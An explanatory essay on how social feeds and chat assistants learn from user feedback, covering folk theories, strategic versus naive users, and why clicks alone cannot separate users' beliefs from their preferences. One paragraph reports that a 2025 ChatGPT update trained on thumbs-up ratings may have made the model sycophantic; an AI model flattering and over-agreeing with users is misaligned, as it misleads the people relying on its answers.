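# Users' beliefs about how feeds and AI assistants respond to their feedback, and how to separate those beliefs from their preferences

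## Recommenders, user feedback and folk theories

A recommender system is software that chooses which songs, videos, posts or products to show each person. It bases most of those choices on records of what the person clicked, played, skipped or searched for, and what other people did with the same items. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate replies with large language models, now learn from their users too. Feedback is anything a user does that either kind of system records and learns from, whether or not the user meant it as a message.

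Many people know roughly that recommenders respond to their feedback, so they skip, like and rate partly because of what they expect the system to do next. Those expectations can be wrong. A system that treats every action as a plain sign of taste will therefore mistake some effects of people's beliefs about the software for their preferences.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on a music player they built, then asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. One participant said they had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated during the session, because they loved the band and punk music generally and wanted to hear similar bands. The thumbs-up reflected a wish for more punk and a belief that this is how to ask for it, but the player recorded just a thumbs-up, which didn't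 show either of these or the participant's dislike of the song.

As it happens, the belief was false for the songs that came next, because the researchers had set the player to pick them at random. (They had promised half of the participants personal recommendations at the end of the study, and the thumbs-up could have counted towards those. The participant's answer does not reveal which half they were in.)

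### How a recommender turns behaviour into a feed

Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how Instagram selects and ranks suggested posts. The system gathers some of the platform's public posts as candidates and looks up signals about them, such as how the user has engaged with similar posts. Machine-learning models use these signals to make predictions, and the posts with the highest predicted value go to the top of the feed.

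Instagram's models predict specific actions, which are narrower than preferences. One estimates how likely the user is to scroll on to the next post, based on how often other people scrolled on after this one and how often the user views posts or scrolls past them. Others estimate how likely the user is to turn on a video's sound or open the author's profile. Another predicts whether the user will click "Interested" if Instagram offers that choice, which is closer to measuring what the user values but is still a prediction of a click.

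Something has to boil all these forecasts down to a single order. X, in the documentation for its feed code, describes one way of doing it: a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. With only likes and replies, that would be

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply).

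As an invented example, suppose a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A post with a 6% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.21 and ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it. A user who thinks that likes determine the ranking would predict the opposite order, and could not discover the mistake from what is on the screen.

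The probabilities come from past behaviour. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press report on the code X released in January 2026, describes a model that works from each user's history of likes, replies, shares and other interactions. X's engineers claim to have removed every hand-designed feature. If that is right, there may be no written rule such as "a like brings more posts by this author" for users to discover. The effect of a like depends on patterns the model learned from many people's histories.

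The system then records how the user responds to the new feed and uses that record in its next predictions. Spotify calls its running interpretation of a listener's habits a "taste profile", and says it is shaped by actions including searching, listening, skipping and saving. Listeners can also influence recommendations more directly, by giving one a thumbs-down to get fewer like it or by excluding a playlist from the profile to reduce its influence. But recommendations also depend on the listener's language, age and rough location, on what other listeners do, and sometimes on a commercial arrangement in which a label marks a song as a priority and pays a commission on its streams. A listener who gives a punk song a thumbs-up and hears more punk the next day has no good way of knowing whether the thumbs-up was the cause.

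Companies also choose what their recommender systems aim for. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, social media companies tune their feeds to increase measures such as session length, engagement and return visits, because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. Spotify says that recommendations should not optimise only for the next click. Either way, a user who tries to steer a feed is guessing what the company wants as well as how its software works.

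### How a chat assistant can learn from its users

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply looks much like a thumbs-up on a song, but chatbots and music services handle the rating differently. An assistant can also learn from the same person in other ways.

Conversations are the largest source. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026), ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations, unless they opt out. This training changes the model itself, so what it learns from one person's chats can affect its replies to everyone.

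According to OpenAI's help centre, when a user taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if that user has opted out. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, likewise stores the whole related conversation when someone uses the thumbs buttons. The rating can also serve as a reward signal, a number the model is trained to increase. OpenAI added such a signal, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, in an April 2025 update. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree.

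With memory, the assistant keeps details from one person's chats and uses them only in that person's later chats. OpenAI puts the memory controls and the control over model training in different parts of ChatGPT's settings. It also offers temporary chats, which create no memories and are not used to improve its models while they remain temporary.

A user who taps thumbs-down hoping for a shorter answer next time is acting on a belief about how that feedback is used. The rating might influence a training run months later, or have no effect, whereas asking for short answers would have worked immediately.

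### Kinds of feedback, and theories about it

Engineers have long divided feedback into explicit and implicit. Explicit feedback is a direct statement of preference, such as a rating or a tap on "Not interested". Implicit feedback is ordinary use, such as clicks and watch time, from which a system infers preference. This division assumes that people aren't trying to communicate their preferences when they are just using a product.

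Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin and found this assumption inadequate. They divided implicit feedback by intention. Intentional implicit feedback is ordinary-looking use meant to steer later recommendations, such as quickly skipping a video the person would normally enjoy because the feed has become repetitive. Unintentional implicit feedback is use without that aim. The act itself may not show which kind it is. People may follow an account because they admire its owner or because they want to inform the platform of an interest, and the platform records a follow in both cases.

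Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between explicit and implicit feedback. Li and colleagues count the like button as implicit, since people often press it out of appreciation, while Cen and colleagues count likes and dislikes as explicit. The disagreement matters little as long as nobody takes "explicit" to mean "sincere". The Blink-182 thumbs-up, for example, was clearly explicit, but it misrepresented the user's opinion of the song.

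People form informal theories to explain how a technical system behaves, and these folk theories guide how they use it. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes them from mental models, which are something like a working blueprint of a system. Folk theories are looser and less mechanical, and include guiding beliefs about the system as a whole. They are often fragmentary, and one person can hold several that do not fit together. People care more about whether a theory is useful than whether it is correct, so they may keep a false one for years if it seems to get them the feed they want.

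Users' feedback depends most on the part of their folk theory called the dynamics belief, which is what a user thinks a given act will do to the system's later output. "If I linger on this video I will get ten more like it" is a dynamics belief. A user can test it, at least in principle, by lingering on some videos and not on others. "The app is spying on me" is a folk theory but not a dynamics belief, because it includes no prediction about how the system will respond to a given act. A dynamics belief is mistaken when the system responds differently than the user expects.

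Set against all this is genuine preference, which is how a person values an item and the later mix of items, apart from any belief about what their feedback does. Both halves are needed. Plenty of people enjoy a cat video and would hate a feed that consisted of cat videos. (People can also be at odds with themselves, and watch junk that they wish they did not watch. Cen and colleagues treat that as a separate phenomenon, and it would exist even if everybody understood the software perfectly.)

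### Naive and strategic users

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) distinguishes naive users, who respond only to the item in front of them, from strategic users, who also consider how their response will change later recommendations. Neither term is a judgement of character; the Blink-182 listener, for example, was strategic and was trying to help.

That paper assumes, for the sake of its mathematics, that users know exactly how the platform works, which its authors call a strong assumption. Their later experiment with the music player drops it, so a strategic user there acts on what they believe about the algorithm, whether or not the belief is correct. People may therefore try carefully to steer an algorithm while being wrong about how it responds, and this possibility matters most here.

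Cen and colleagues illustrate strategic behaviour with a cat video, and a version of their example can separate four cases. Suppose four viewers have identical preferences. Each would enjoy the video to the end but wants few others like it. Suppose also that the system responds to both watch time and likes by sending more such videos.

| Viewer | Belief about the system | What the viewer does | What comes next |
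|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Knows that the system learns, but takes no account of it | Watches to the end and taps "like" | Many cat videos |
| Strategic, with a true belief | Watch time and likes both bring more | Swipes away early | Few cat videos |
| Strategic, with a false belief | Only likes bring more | Watches to the end, withholds the like | Many cat videos |
| Unaware | Does not know that the system learns from viewing or likes | Watches to the end and taps "like" | Many cat videos |

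Now suppose the company takes these records at face value, as is usual, and interprets them as if every user were naive. It correctly infers what the naive viewer thinks of the video, but learns nothing about how many more the viewer wants. It misreads the viewer with the true belief, because an early swipe looks like dislike. Yet this viewer is the only one of the four who ends up with the feed they wanted. The wrong inference does no harm until the company uses the record for something else, such as training a different recommender, where Cen and colleagues (2023) expect it to cause problems.

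The viewer with the false belief is worse off. Watching to the end accurately reflected their enjoyment, but they did not know it would also bring them more of the same. If they had known how the system responds, they would have swiped away. Feedback is misinformed if the user would have given different feedback with that knowledge. A false belief does not always lead to misinformed feedback. Someone who thinks a like counts for twice what it does might press the button on the same occasions after learning the truth.

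An unaware viewer leaves the same record as a naive one, and Cen and colleagues' definition of a naive user, as one who behaves "as though" unaware, covers both. But an unaware viewer may change behavior on learning how the feed works, whereas a naive viewer already knows and carries on as before. In research that the 2023 paper cites, TikTok users changed their behavior when they learned that the platform used their scrolling to curate their feeds. If a viewer does change, the earlier feedback was misinformed too, even though it wasn't strategic. A sharper example is a chat assistant user who has opted out of training and taps thumbs-up without knowing that the whole conversation may be sent with the rating.

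### Working back from actions to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that achieves a goal, expressed as a reward, while the inverse version searches for a reward that would make observed behaviour sensible. To do that, it needs an assumption about what people think their actions will do. Someone who pours vinegar into a kettle wants to descale it if they know it is vinegar, but wants tea if they think it is water. An observer who assumes that people always know what they are pouring will wrongly conclude that some of them want vinegar in their tea. Similarly, what a thumbs-up reveals about a user's preferences depends on what the user thinks the recommender will do in response. Collecting more thumbs-ups of the same sort may not help, which makes this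 a question of identification, meaning whether even unlimited data of a given kind could determine an unknown quantity.

Users' behaviour can misrepresent their tastes for reasons other than their beliefs about the system. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes listeners who play music to fall asleep, put on songs for their children or share an account, and who do not want that music reflected in their recommendations. Their plays would distort a recommender's estimate of their tastes even if they had no beliefs about how it works. Beliefs are harder to deal with in one respect, because they can shift whenever the company changes the product or users hear something new about it.

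Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new recommendation algorithm and sees engagement rise. Users might like the new recommendations less and be pressing "like" more often to push the algorithm towards something else, but the platform would usually conclude that they prefer the new recommendations and adopt the algorithm. To make that decision well, it needs to know how much a like or a skip reflects what users want, and how much it reflects only what they think the button does.

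## Why the same clicks fit different preferences

Cen and colleagues based their music-player experiment on a very simple model of how tastes and beliefs combine in a user's feedback. Even in this model, people with opposite tastes can behave identically.

### What naive and strategic users maximise

In the model, the platform recommends an item Z and the user responds with a behaviour B, which can combine several acts, such as listening for 50 seconds and tapping "like". The user receives a payoff U(Z, B), which is how good it is for them to respond to that item in that way. This happens T times, and T is the user's horizon.

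The user also believes that the platform picks items with some algorithm, A, which takes every item and response so far and returns the next item. A is a dynamics belief written as a function.

A naive user follows a policy (a rule for responding to items) that considers only the present payoff:

for each item Z, choose the B that makes U(Z, B) largest.

A strategic user chooses the policy that makes the expected total payoff over all T steps largest:

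U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + the payoff at step T,

where the later items are the ones A would recommend after the user's earlier responses. If T is 1 there are no later items, and the two policies are the same.

Neither formula includes the platform's real algorithm. A listener who skips a jazz track to get less jazz has to decide before the next track arrives, so the skip can depend only on what they expect it to do. The software's actual response to the skip determines the next track, and so how well the plan works. That response could also change the listener's belief over time, but Cen and colleagues keep the belief fixed and leave how users learn it to later work.

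In the 2023 model, users' beliefs about the algorithm are correct. Cen and colleagues expected strategic users to cause worse problems if their knowledge was imperfect, but did not work out that case.

Cen and colleagues point out that a listener may enjoy 50 seconds of a song just as much whether they tap "like" or "dislike" during it. If so, U gives a naive listener no reason to choose either button, while a strategic listener chooses entirely by what they expect to hear next. Sitting through a bad song is immediately unpleasant, so listening time can depend less on dynamics beliefs than explicit feedback does.

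Cen and colleagues used the model to derive predictions, for instance that changing what people believe about the algorithm should change what strategic users do but not what naive users do. They did not estimate U or either policy from their participants' behaviour.

### Three viewers who watch equally often

The model shrinks to a single line if the user has only one decision to make, which is whether to watch a cat video or scroll past it. Write the net pull of watching as

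D = e + n × b × v.

Here e is how much the user enjoys watching this video now, compared with scrolling past, and n is the number of later slots they have in mind, which is 10 throughout. They believe watching will raise the share of cat videos in those slots by b, so b = 0.2 means they expect two extra cat videos in the next ten. A later cat video is worth v to them, compared with whatever it replaces. The product n × b × v is the effect they believe watching will have on their later feed, in the same units as e.

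People don't respond the same way every time, so D sets a probability:

chance of watching = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)).

At D = 0 the user watches half the time, and the chance rises towards 100% as D grows. The randomness represents influences on the user at that moment that an observer can't see. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices, and shows that the two fields arrived at this kind of formula independently.

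Now take three users. (Their letters have nothing to do with the A and B of the model above.)

| User | e | b | v | Effect of the later feed on the choice | D | Chance of watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | any | any | 0, because A ignores the future | 1 | 73% |
| B | 3 | 0.2 | −1 | 10 × 0.2 × (−1) = −2 | 1 | 73% |
| C | −1 | 0.2 | +1 | 10 × 0.2 × 1 = +2 | 1 | 73% |

User B loves the cat video, but later cat videos would take the place of videos B likes even more. For example, a cat video might be worth 3 to B, and the cooking video it would replace might be worth 4. So B sometimes scrolls past a video they would have enjoyed. User C finds this cat video tedious but usually watches it anyway, hoping to get more cats in their feed. C is in much the same position as the Blink-182 listener.

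Reading the clicks at face value means converting the 73% back into D = 1 and treating D as enjoyment. This is correct for User A, but it puts User B's enjoyment at a third of its real value and gets the sign wrong for User C. If the platform then sends all three more cat videos, B's feed gets worse and C's gets better. The effect on A's feed is unknown, because A's choices contain no information about v.

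None of these percentages depends on how the platform actually responds to a view. Suppose that watching raises the share of cat videos by only 0.05, or half a video in ten. B and C still watch 73% of the time, because they still believe the increase is 0.2. If B knew the true increase, D would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and B would watch 92% of the time. B's feedback is therefore misinformed, but B would leave the same record if the belief were correct.

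In the example, ten later cat videos are worth ten times as much as one, though most people would tire of them before the tenth. Cen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the underlying model, which adds up payoffs item by item and so can't represent a user who wants variety for its own sake. They suggest defining the payoff over whole sequences of content, which would be more realistic but would require the platform to infer more from the same clicks.

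The 73% is still a good forecast of what all three will do tomorrow, as long as the feed and their beliefs stay the same. But economists need to know the preferences to predict the effect of something new. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars very heavily for so long that past sales are little help in predicting what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish drivers want from a car, and used those preferences to simulate tax rates the country had never tried. A platform that plans to change how its feed responds to viewing likewise needs to know e, b and v separately.

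### Counting equations and unknowns

A test of identification starts by assuming that the platform has unlimited clicks, which *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls "infinite, exhaustive samples".

With endless records of one viewer facing cat videos, the platform learns that the chance of watching is 73.1%, and hence that D = 1. That is a single equation:

e + 10 × b × v = 1.

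The equation has three unknowns, e, b and v, even if the platform knows that n is 10. For any values of b and v, some value of e makes the equation hold. For example, if b = 0.5 and v = −2, then e is 11, which describes someone who loves the video but dislikes its consequences.

A hundred records would put D between about 0.6 and 1.4, and ten thousand would put it between about 0.96 and 1.04. The platform becomes very sure of the sum and learns nothing about its parts. (Even this is generous. No one sees the same cat video ten thousand times, so a real platform has to pool similar videos or similar people, and assume that e, b and v are the same for all of them.)

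Recording more kinds of content or feedback does not solve this problem. Suppose the platform records one user's viewing for 20 kinds of video, and the user believes watching has the same effect for every kind. This gives 20 equations with 41 unknowns: 20 values of e, 20 values of v and one b. Recording likes as well brings the equations to 40. But tapping "like" has its own immediate appeal for each kind of video and its own believed effect on the feed, which adds 21 unknowns for a total of 62. The gap grows from 21 to 22. Each new type of record adds at least as many unknowns as equations, so the unknowns always outnumber the equations.

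Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records, but the right thing to do for the user differs between them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that any procedure that uses only the records must be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds, however many records it has.

Users B and C fit this exactly. Adding cat videos to the feed is the wrong choice for B and the right one for C. A procedure that uses only viewing records will add them with the same probability, q, for both users. It is then right about C with probability q and right about B with probability 1 − q. These can't both be more than a half, so in the worse case the procedure does no better than a coin toss. This result concerns only the worst case. A platform with good reason to think most of its users were like B could do better on average, but that reason would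 have to come from something other than the viewing records.

The same thing happens when people train chat assistants by choosing the better of two replies. In Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the log-odds of a choice are

default + attention × (difference in value between the replies),

where the default covers such things as the order of the replies. An even split may mean that the replies are equally good, or that one is much better in a way the rater didn't notice. Xing proves that choices alone do not separate value, attention and default. His model has nothing to do with what raters believe about the system, but it has the same structure as D, a sum in which one part is a product.

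Xing's paper distinguishes this ambiguity from an ordinary shortage of data. If a rater is half as attentive, it takes roughly four times as many labels to tell which reply is better, but collecting more labels does solve the problem. If nobody knows the rater's attention or the default, more labels of the same kind don't reduce the ambiguity.

Economists have compared numbers of equations and unknowns in this way for decades, usually for models in which a person moves among several situations and chooses among several actions in each. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) finds 2JK equations and 2JK + J + 1 unknowns for J situations and K actions. With 10 situations and 2 actions, that is 40 equations and 51 unknowns, so the economist must add at least 11 restrictions.

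The count of 51 unknowns leaves out beliefs because it treats the effects of each action as known. It can do so because economists usually assume that people expect what really happens. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) takes people's expectations directly from the observed course of events by assuming they are rational, and *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) describes that assumption as standard in the field. For the cat video, it would mean measuring how much watching really changes the feed and using the result as b. This may be reasonable for people who have made the same kind of decision for years and can see the results. But users of a feed can't see how watching a video changes it, and if they are wrong about the effect, their error ends up in the estimates of e and v.

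### Any behaviour fits any preference

The three viewers are all sensible, in that each does what is best given what they believe and how far ahead they look. Preferences are harder to infer if the observer also has to work out how sensible somebody is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases, false beliefs and failures to think ahead. An observer tries to find a pair (p, R) that produces the person's behaviour.

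They assume this observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching would add nothing. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants.

Three of the pairs that always fit are plainly absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts for no reason. In another, they want to do exactly what they do, and are perfectly rational. In the third, they hate everything they do and are perfectly irrational, always choosing what they want least. Reversing both halves of any reasonable explanation also gives a pair that fits the same clicks. User B would then dislike the cat video, want a feed full of cats, and reliably pick the worse option.

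Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this problem can't be solved by preferring the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually choose among the endless theories that fit any set of data. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Every pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the absurd pairs contain hardly anything else, so they are among the simplest. A believable account of a person also has to specify which biases they have and how strong each one is, which makes it longer.

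That last step is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments about how complicated human biases are. The argument about reversal doesn't depend on it. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length of a program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

Their most lifelike example concerns beliefs. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one hand would beat it, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and believe, based on the odds, that he probably has nothing. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her motives and her beliefs about Bob's cards are opposite in the two cases, but both lead her to call.

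Someone who knew Alice could find out what she wants by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this relies on assumptions, such as that she plays to get what she wants. Their theorem still allows preferences to be known. People often agree about what others want, which suggests that they share some assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would determine the rest.

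### What has to be assumed

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to turn that hope into a method. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, since the reversed person also plans consistently. So they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. They then trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated agents on small grid maps. Some agents were short-sighted, and others misjudged how likely their moves were to go wrong.

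In the experiment, learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong kind of bias, but the network's inaccurate planning hurt performance far more than the learning helped. The agents were also much simpler than people, so the experiment is weak evidence about human users either way. It does show which assumptions can avoid the impossibility result in principle.

For feeds, the least demanding assumption is that people try to get what they want and mostly act in ways that would work if their beliefs were right. Few would object to this, and it rules out the reversed User B. But it doesn't distinguish between the original three viewers, because they all satisfy it.

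A second assumption has to be that the platform knows, or can narrow down, what each user thinks watching does and whether they take that effect into account. Suppose it learns that a viewer looks ten slots ahead and believes b = 0.2. Knowing b removes one of the three unknowns and leaves e + 2v = 1, which B and C both still satisfy, one with e = 3 and v = −1 and the other with e = −1 and v = 1.

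More generally, even an observer who knows exactly how actions affect the future can recover a person's rewards only up to a "potential", according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). In effect, the observer can move value between an act and the situation it leads to without changing what the person would do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls a known model of a person's beliefs complete if any two sets of preferences that would produce the same feedback also agree on the values the observer wants to learn. The feedback is then enough to determine those values. For the cat video, b = 0.2 is not complete, because a whole line of possible tastes fits the same feedback.

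So the platform also needs a way to separate what users enjoy now from what they want in their later feed. One option is to assume that tapping "like" is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself, and that people do it only for its effect. In the example with 20 kinds of video, this assumption removes 20 unknowns, leaving 42 and only 40 equations to solve for them. The platform is then two pieces of information short. If it could find out what the user believes about watching and what they believe about liking, it could solve for everything else.

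For instance, suppose B and C both think that a like raises the share of cat videos by 0.3. B's pull towards tapping "like" is 10 × 0.3 × (−1) = −3, so B likes about 5% of cat videos, while C likes about 95%. Their likes now differ sharply even though their viewing records are identical. But the assumption that the button has no immediate appeal is often false. In the interviews by Li and colleagues, people often pressed "like" out of appreciation. The method also fails for a naive user such as A, who would tap at random if the button had no appeal. The platform would then wrongly conclude that A is indifferent to later cat videos.

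Instead of making more assumptions, researchers can collect different data, such as choices users make when they know that what they view won't affect the feed. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) favours recording how people behave in tasks where the researcher already knows what they want. It cites work by Reddy and colleagues that used such tasks to infer what people believed about the effects of their actions.

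Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose showing people pairs of short sequences of events and asking which they prefer. They model each choice as depending on the rewards within a sequence plus the value the person expects after it ends. With enough comparisons, one can separate the rewards from the expected value even when the person's expectations are wrong, because a mistake about the future affects only the expected value.

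That result rests on two axioms. The first is that a reward function can express what the person wants in the long run. The second is that the person judges every sequence by imagining the same kind of future, in which the effects of any one sequence eventually fade. Many users may think of their feeds this way, but the second axiom does not hold for someone who is convinced that one careless tap on a cat video will ruin their feed for good.

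## Finding out what people believe about feeds and search

The platform in the cat-video example needs to know b, the effect each viewer thinks watching will have on their later feed, to interpret its viewers' clicks. Viewing records don't contain b, so the obvious way to find out is to ask people. Researchers have done this for more than a decade, mostly in interviews.

People hold these beliefs in a less precise form than the model uses. They say that an app learns from a fast swipe, or that one search took over their feed for weeks, but they don't expect a view to add exactly two cat videos to the next ten. People who are asked about "the algorithm" can also learn from the question that there is one, so a researcher may record a belief that the question created and that never affected what they clicked.

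### Open interviews

In an open interview, people explain in their own words what they do and why. Li and colleagues conducted open interviews between December 2022 and April 2023, mostly with people aged 18 to 25. They asked what participants used the apps for, how they understood the recommendations, and how they responded to the algorithms, for example to avoid content they didn't want.

Of the 34 participants, 21 had marked posts as "Not interested", 20 had ignored or swiped past posts on purpose, and 19 had searched for things to change their feeds. Fourteen had clicked on posts to get more of the same. Twelve had left an app for a while or switched to another, and one of them thought this would let the system "cool down". Only two had liked posts to change their feeds.

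The other 32 may also think likes have an effect. Someone who loves a punk song and wants more punk will press "like" whether or not they believe it brings more, so the researchers wouldn't count that like as steering. The counts also depend on what participants remembered and thought worth mentioning. Li and colleagues classed an act as unintentional if the participant reported no intention behind it, and people may forget why they swiped.

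The participants' reasons are more useful than the counts. One woman used "Not interested" only for content she "deeply detested" and swiped past everything else. Another avoided the button because she believed that if many people pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it. A platform that treats a swipe as a sign of milder dislike than "Not interested" would be right about the first woman but could underestimate the second woman's dislike, since she may swipe past a post she detests so that others can still see it.

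Some participants also had beliefs about how strongly and quickly the system responds. One thought that after finishing a single long video, she had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to counteract its effect. Another described the button as "not a one-time solution". She suspected that the platform first reduced the unwanted content slightly to see whether she noticed, and reduced it further only if she kept complaining. If she is wrong, some of her repeated complaints are misinformed feedback, and a platform that counts them will overestimate how much she dislikes the content.

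Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they could not get rid of. Nine scrolled away quickly, hoping TikTok would register how little they had watched. Four tried to crowd out the unwanted videos by searching for, rewatching or commenting on things they did want. Only two used "Not interested", and both said the button was hard to find. This difficulty might explain part of the difference from the 21 of 34 in China, although the samples are small and the apps differ. So a researcher can't take rare use of a button as evidence that people think it is useless.

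These participants said that most of what they tried had little or no success. One filtered out "marriage", "bride", "engagement" and several related words. Videos tagged with those words disappeared, but wedding videos with other tags kept coming. Another deleted their account. Vera and Ghosh call this "algorithmic persistence", meaning that the feed seems not to respond however hard the user objects. They present the idea as exploratory. That caution is appropriate because they chose their participants from people who had described unwanted content on a recruitment form. Their interviews can show what such people believe and try, but not how many TikTok users have the problem.

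Vera and Ghosh's published interview questions show how wording can shape an answer. They asked "Is it hard to leave?" and followed up with "Why do you think it's so hard to leave?" Anyone who answers the second question has accepted that it is hard and is recalling or inventing a reason. They also asked whether the algorithm knows participants better than they know themselves, which some participants might never have considered. The questions could have created some of the explanations, but not the complaints, which came before the interview.

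### Interviews around an altered display

People who don't know that software selects their posts can't say much about how it chooses them. One solution is to show them a different version of their own feed and ask them to explain the difference.

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, did this with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. To find out who already knew about the filtering without giving it away, they first asked participants to imagine that a friend, Sarah, had posted a story visible to all her friends, and asked whether it would appear in their own feed. They also asked why participants might have missed stories in the past. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They thought they missed stories because they scrolled too fast or did not visit often enough.

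The researchers then opened FeedVis, an application they had built, which showed every story from a participant's friends in one column and the stories Facebook had selected in another. One woman compared the experience to "waking up in 'the Matrix'". Seven participants had assumed that the friends missing from their feeds did not post. Others had decided that a friend was deliberately not sharing with them. These participants explained what they saw by their friends' behavior, so an interviewer who asked only about the algorithm would have missed their theories.

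FeedVis also let participants say what they would have preferred. On average they moved 43% of the friends listed to a different category, such as from "rarely shown" to "mostly shown", but moved only 17% of a sample of stories between "shown" and "hidden". Their opinion of Facebook's selection evidently depended on whether they were judging friends or stories.

A second paper by most of the same researchers, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016), describes ten folk theories that participants had about how Facebook chose posts. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists them with quotations. According to the "personal engagement theory", interacting with a friend brings more of that friend's posts, while in the "control panel theory" the feed depends on settings and actions such as hiding a post. Other theories were that Facebook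 favoured popular stories, original photos, new friends or friends who posted a lot, or that it chose at random.

The researchers then asked participants how they would change their own feeds. Participants used only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and control panel, and eight of the 40 couldn't think of any way to do it. Most of the other theories concern things a reader can't do much about, such as how popular a story is. These are folk theories without a dynamics belief, so knowing that someone holds one doesn't help much in interpreting their likes.

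One participant combined the two usable theories: "When I 'like' something, I usually hide it from my News Feed." They enjoyed the post but did not want to hear about the subject all the time, so they hid it to cancel the effect they expected the like to have. User B was in the same position with the cat video, but had only one action available and so had to choose between enjoying the video and protecting the feed.

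*First I "like" it, then I hide it* reports that people who saw hints of how the feed worked could develop theories quickly. This helps designers who want to make a feed more understandable, but it makes existing beliefs harder to measure. One participant guessed that Facebook favoured new friends while trying to explain why a particular friend was in FeedVis's "mostly shown" column, and may have formed the theory only at that moment. Because the researchers interviewed people both before and during the displays, it is possible to separate the theories people already had from those they formed on the spot, which can't explain their past feedback.

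The study seems to have changed participants' later feedback too. Eslami and colleagues emailed them two to six months afterwards, and 21 of the 30 who replied said they had started trying to influence what they saw. Ten said they had changed how they interacted with friends. One had become choosier about clicking "like" because it affected the feed, while others liked more posts to keep certain friends appearing. But the email had given "I 'like' more posts now" and switching to the "Most Recent" setting as examples of possible changes, and some replies repeated both. Some people may have just agreed with a suggestion, and nobody checked their replies against their activity on Facebook.

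To test whether merely seeing a control makes people feel in control, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 people browse a Twitter feed with a working control, a fake control or none. The placebo effect was much smaller than the original research had reported. This gives less reason to worry about fake controls, but a button that does nothing is a weaker prompt than an hour spent with a researcher looking at everything Facebook left out of the feed.

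### Where theories come from and how people revise them

If a few minutes with a new display can change what people believe, ordinary use of an app can too. DeVito and colleagues asked 28 people, mostly students, where they got their theories about who would see their own posts on Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. The interviews offer no direct evidence about what people expect liking or skipping to do, but people may well learn about that in similar ways.

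About nine in ten participants based their beliefs at least partly on the platform itself, for example by noticing which friends kept appearing. Half combined this with outside sources such as friends and news articles. One participant had suspected for years that likes and comments influenced the Facebook feed, and became confident when her boyfriend, who had read it in a Reddit post, said so. Those who relied only on the platform all had above-average internet skills, and those who relied only on other people or the media all had below-average skills.

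People can also infer how a feed works from its buttons. One participant had noticed that Facebook offered a way to ask for less content of a certain kind, and concluded that content must be important in how Facebook chooses what to show. This is a reasonable guess, but it means a company can give users a belief about its algorithm just by adding a button.

DeVito and colleagues also tested how firmly people held their theories. As each participant talked, the interviewer wrote every factor they mentioned on a card. The participant arranged the cards to show how the platform chose an audience for their posts. The interviewer then handed over cards with factors from earlier research that the participant had not mentioned, and invited them to rearrange everything. Interviewers told participants that there were no wrong answers and that they themselves didn't know how the platform really worked.

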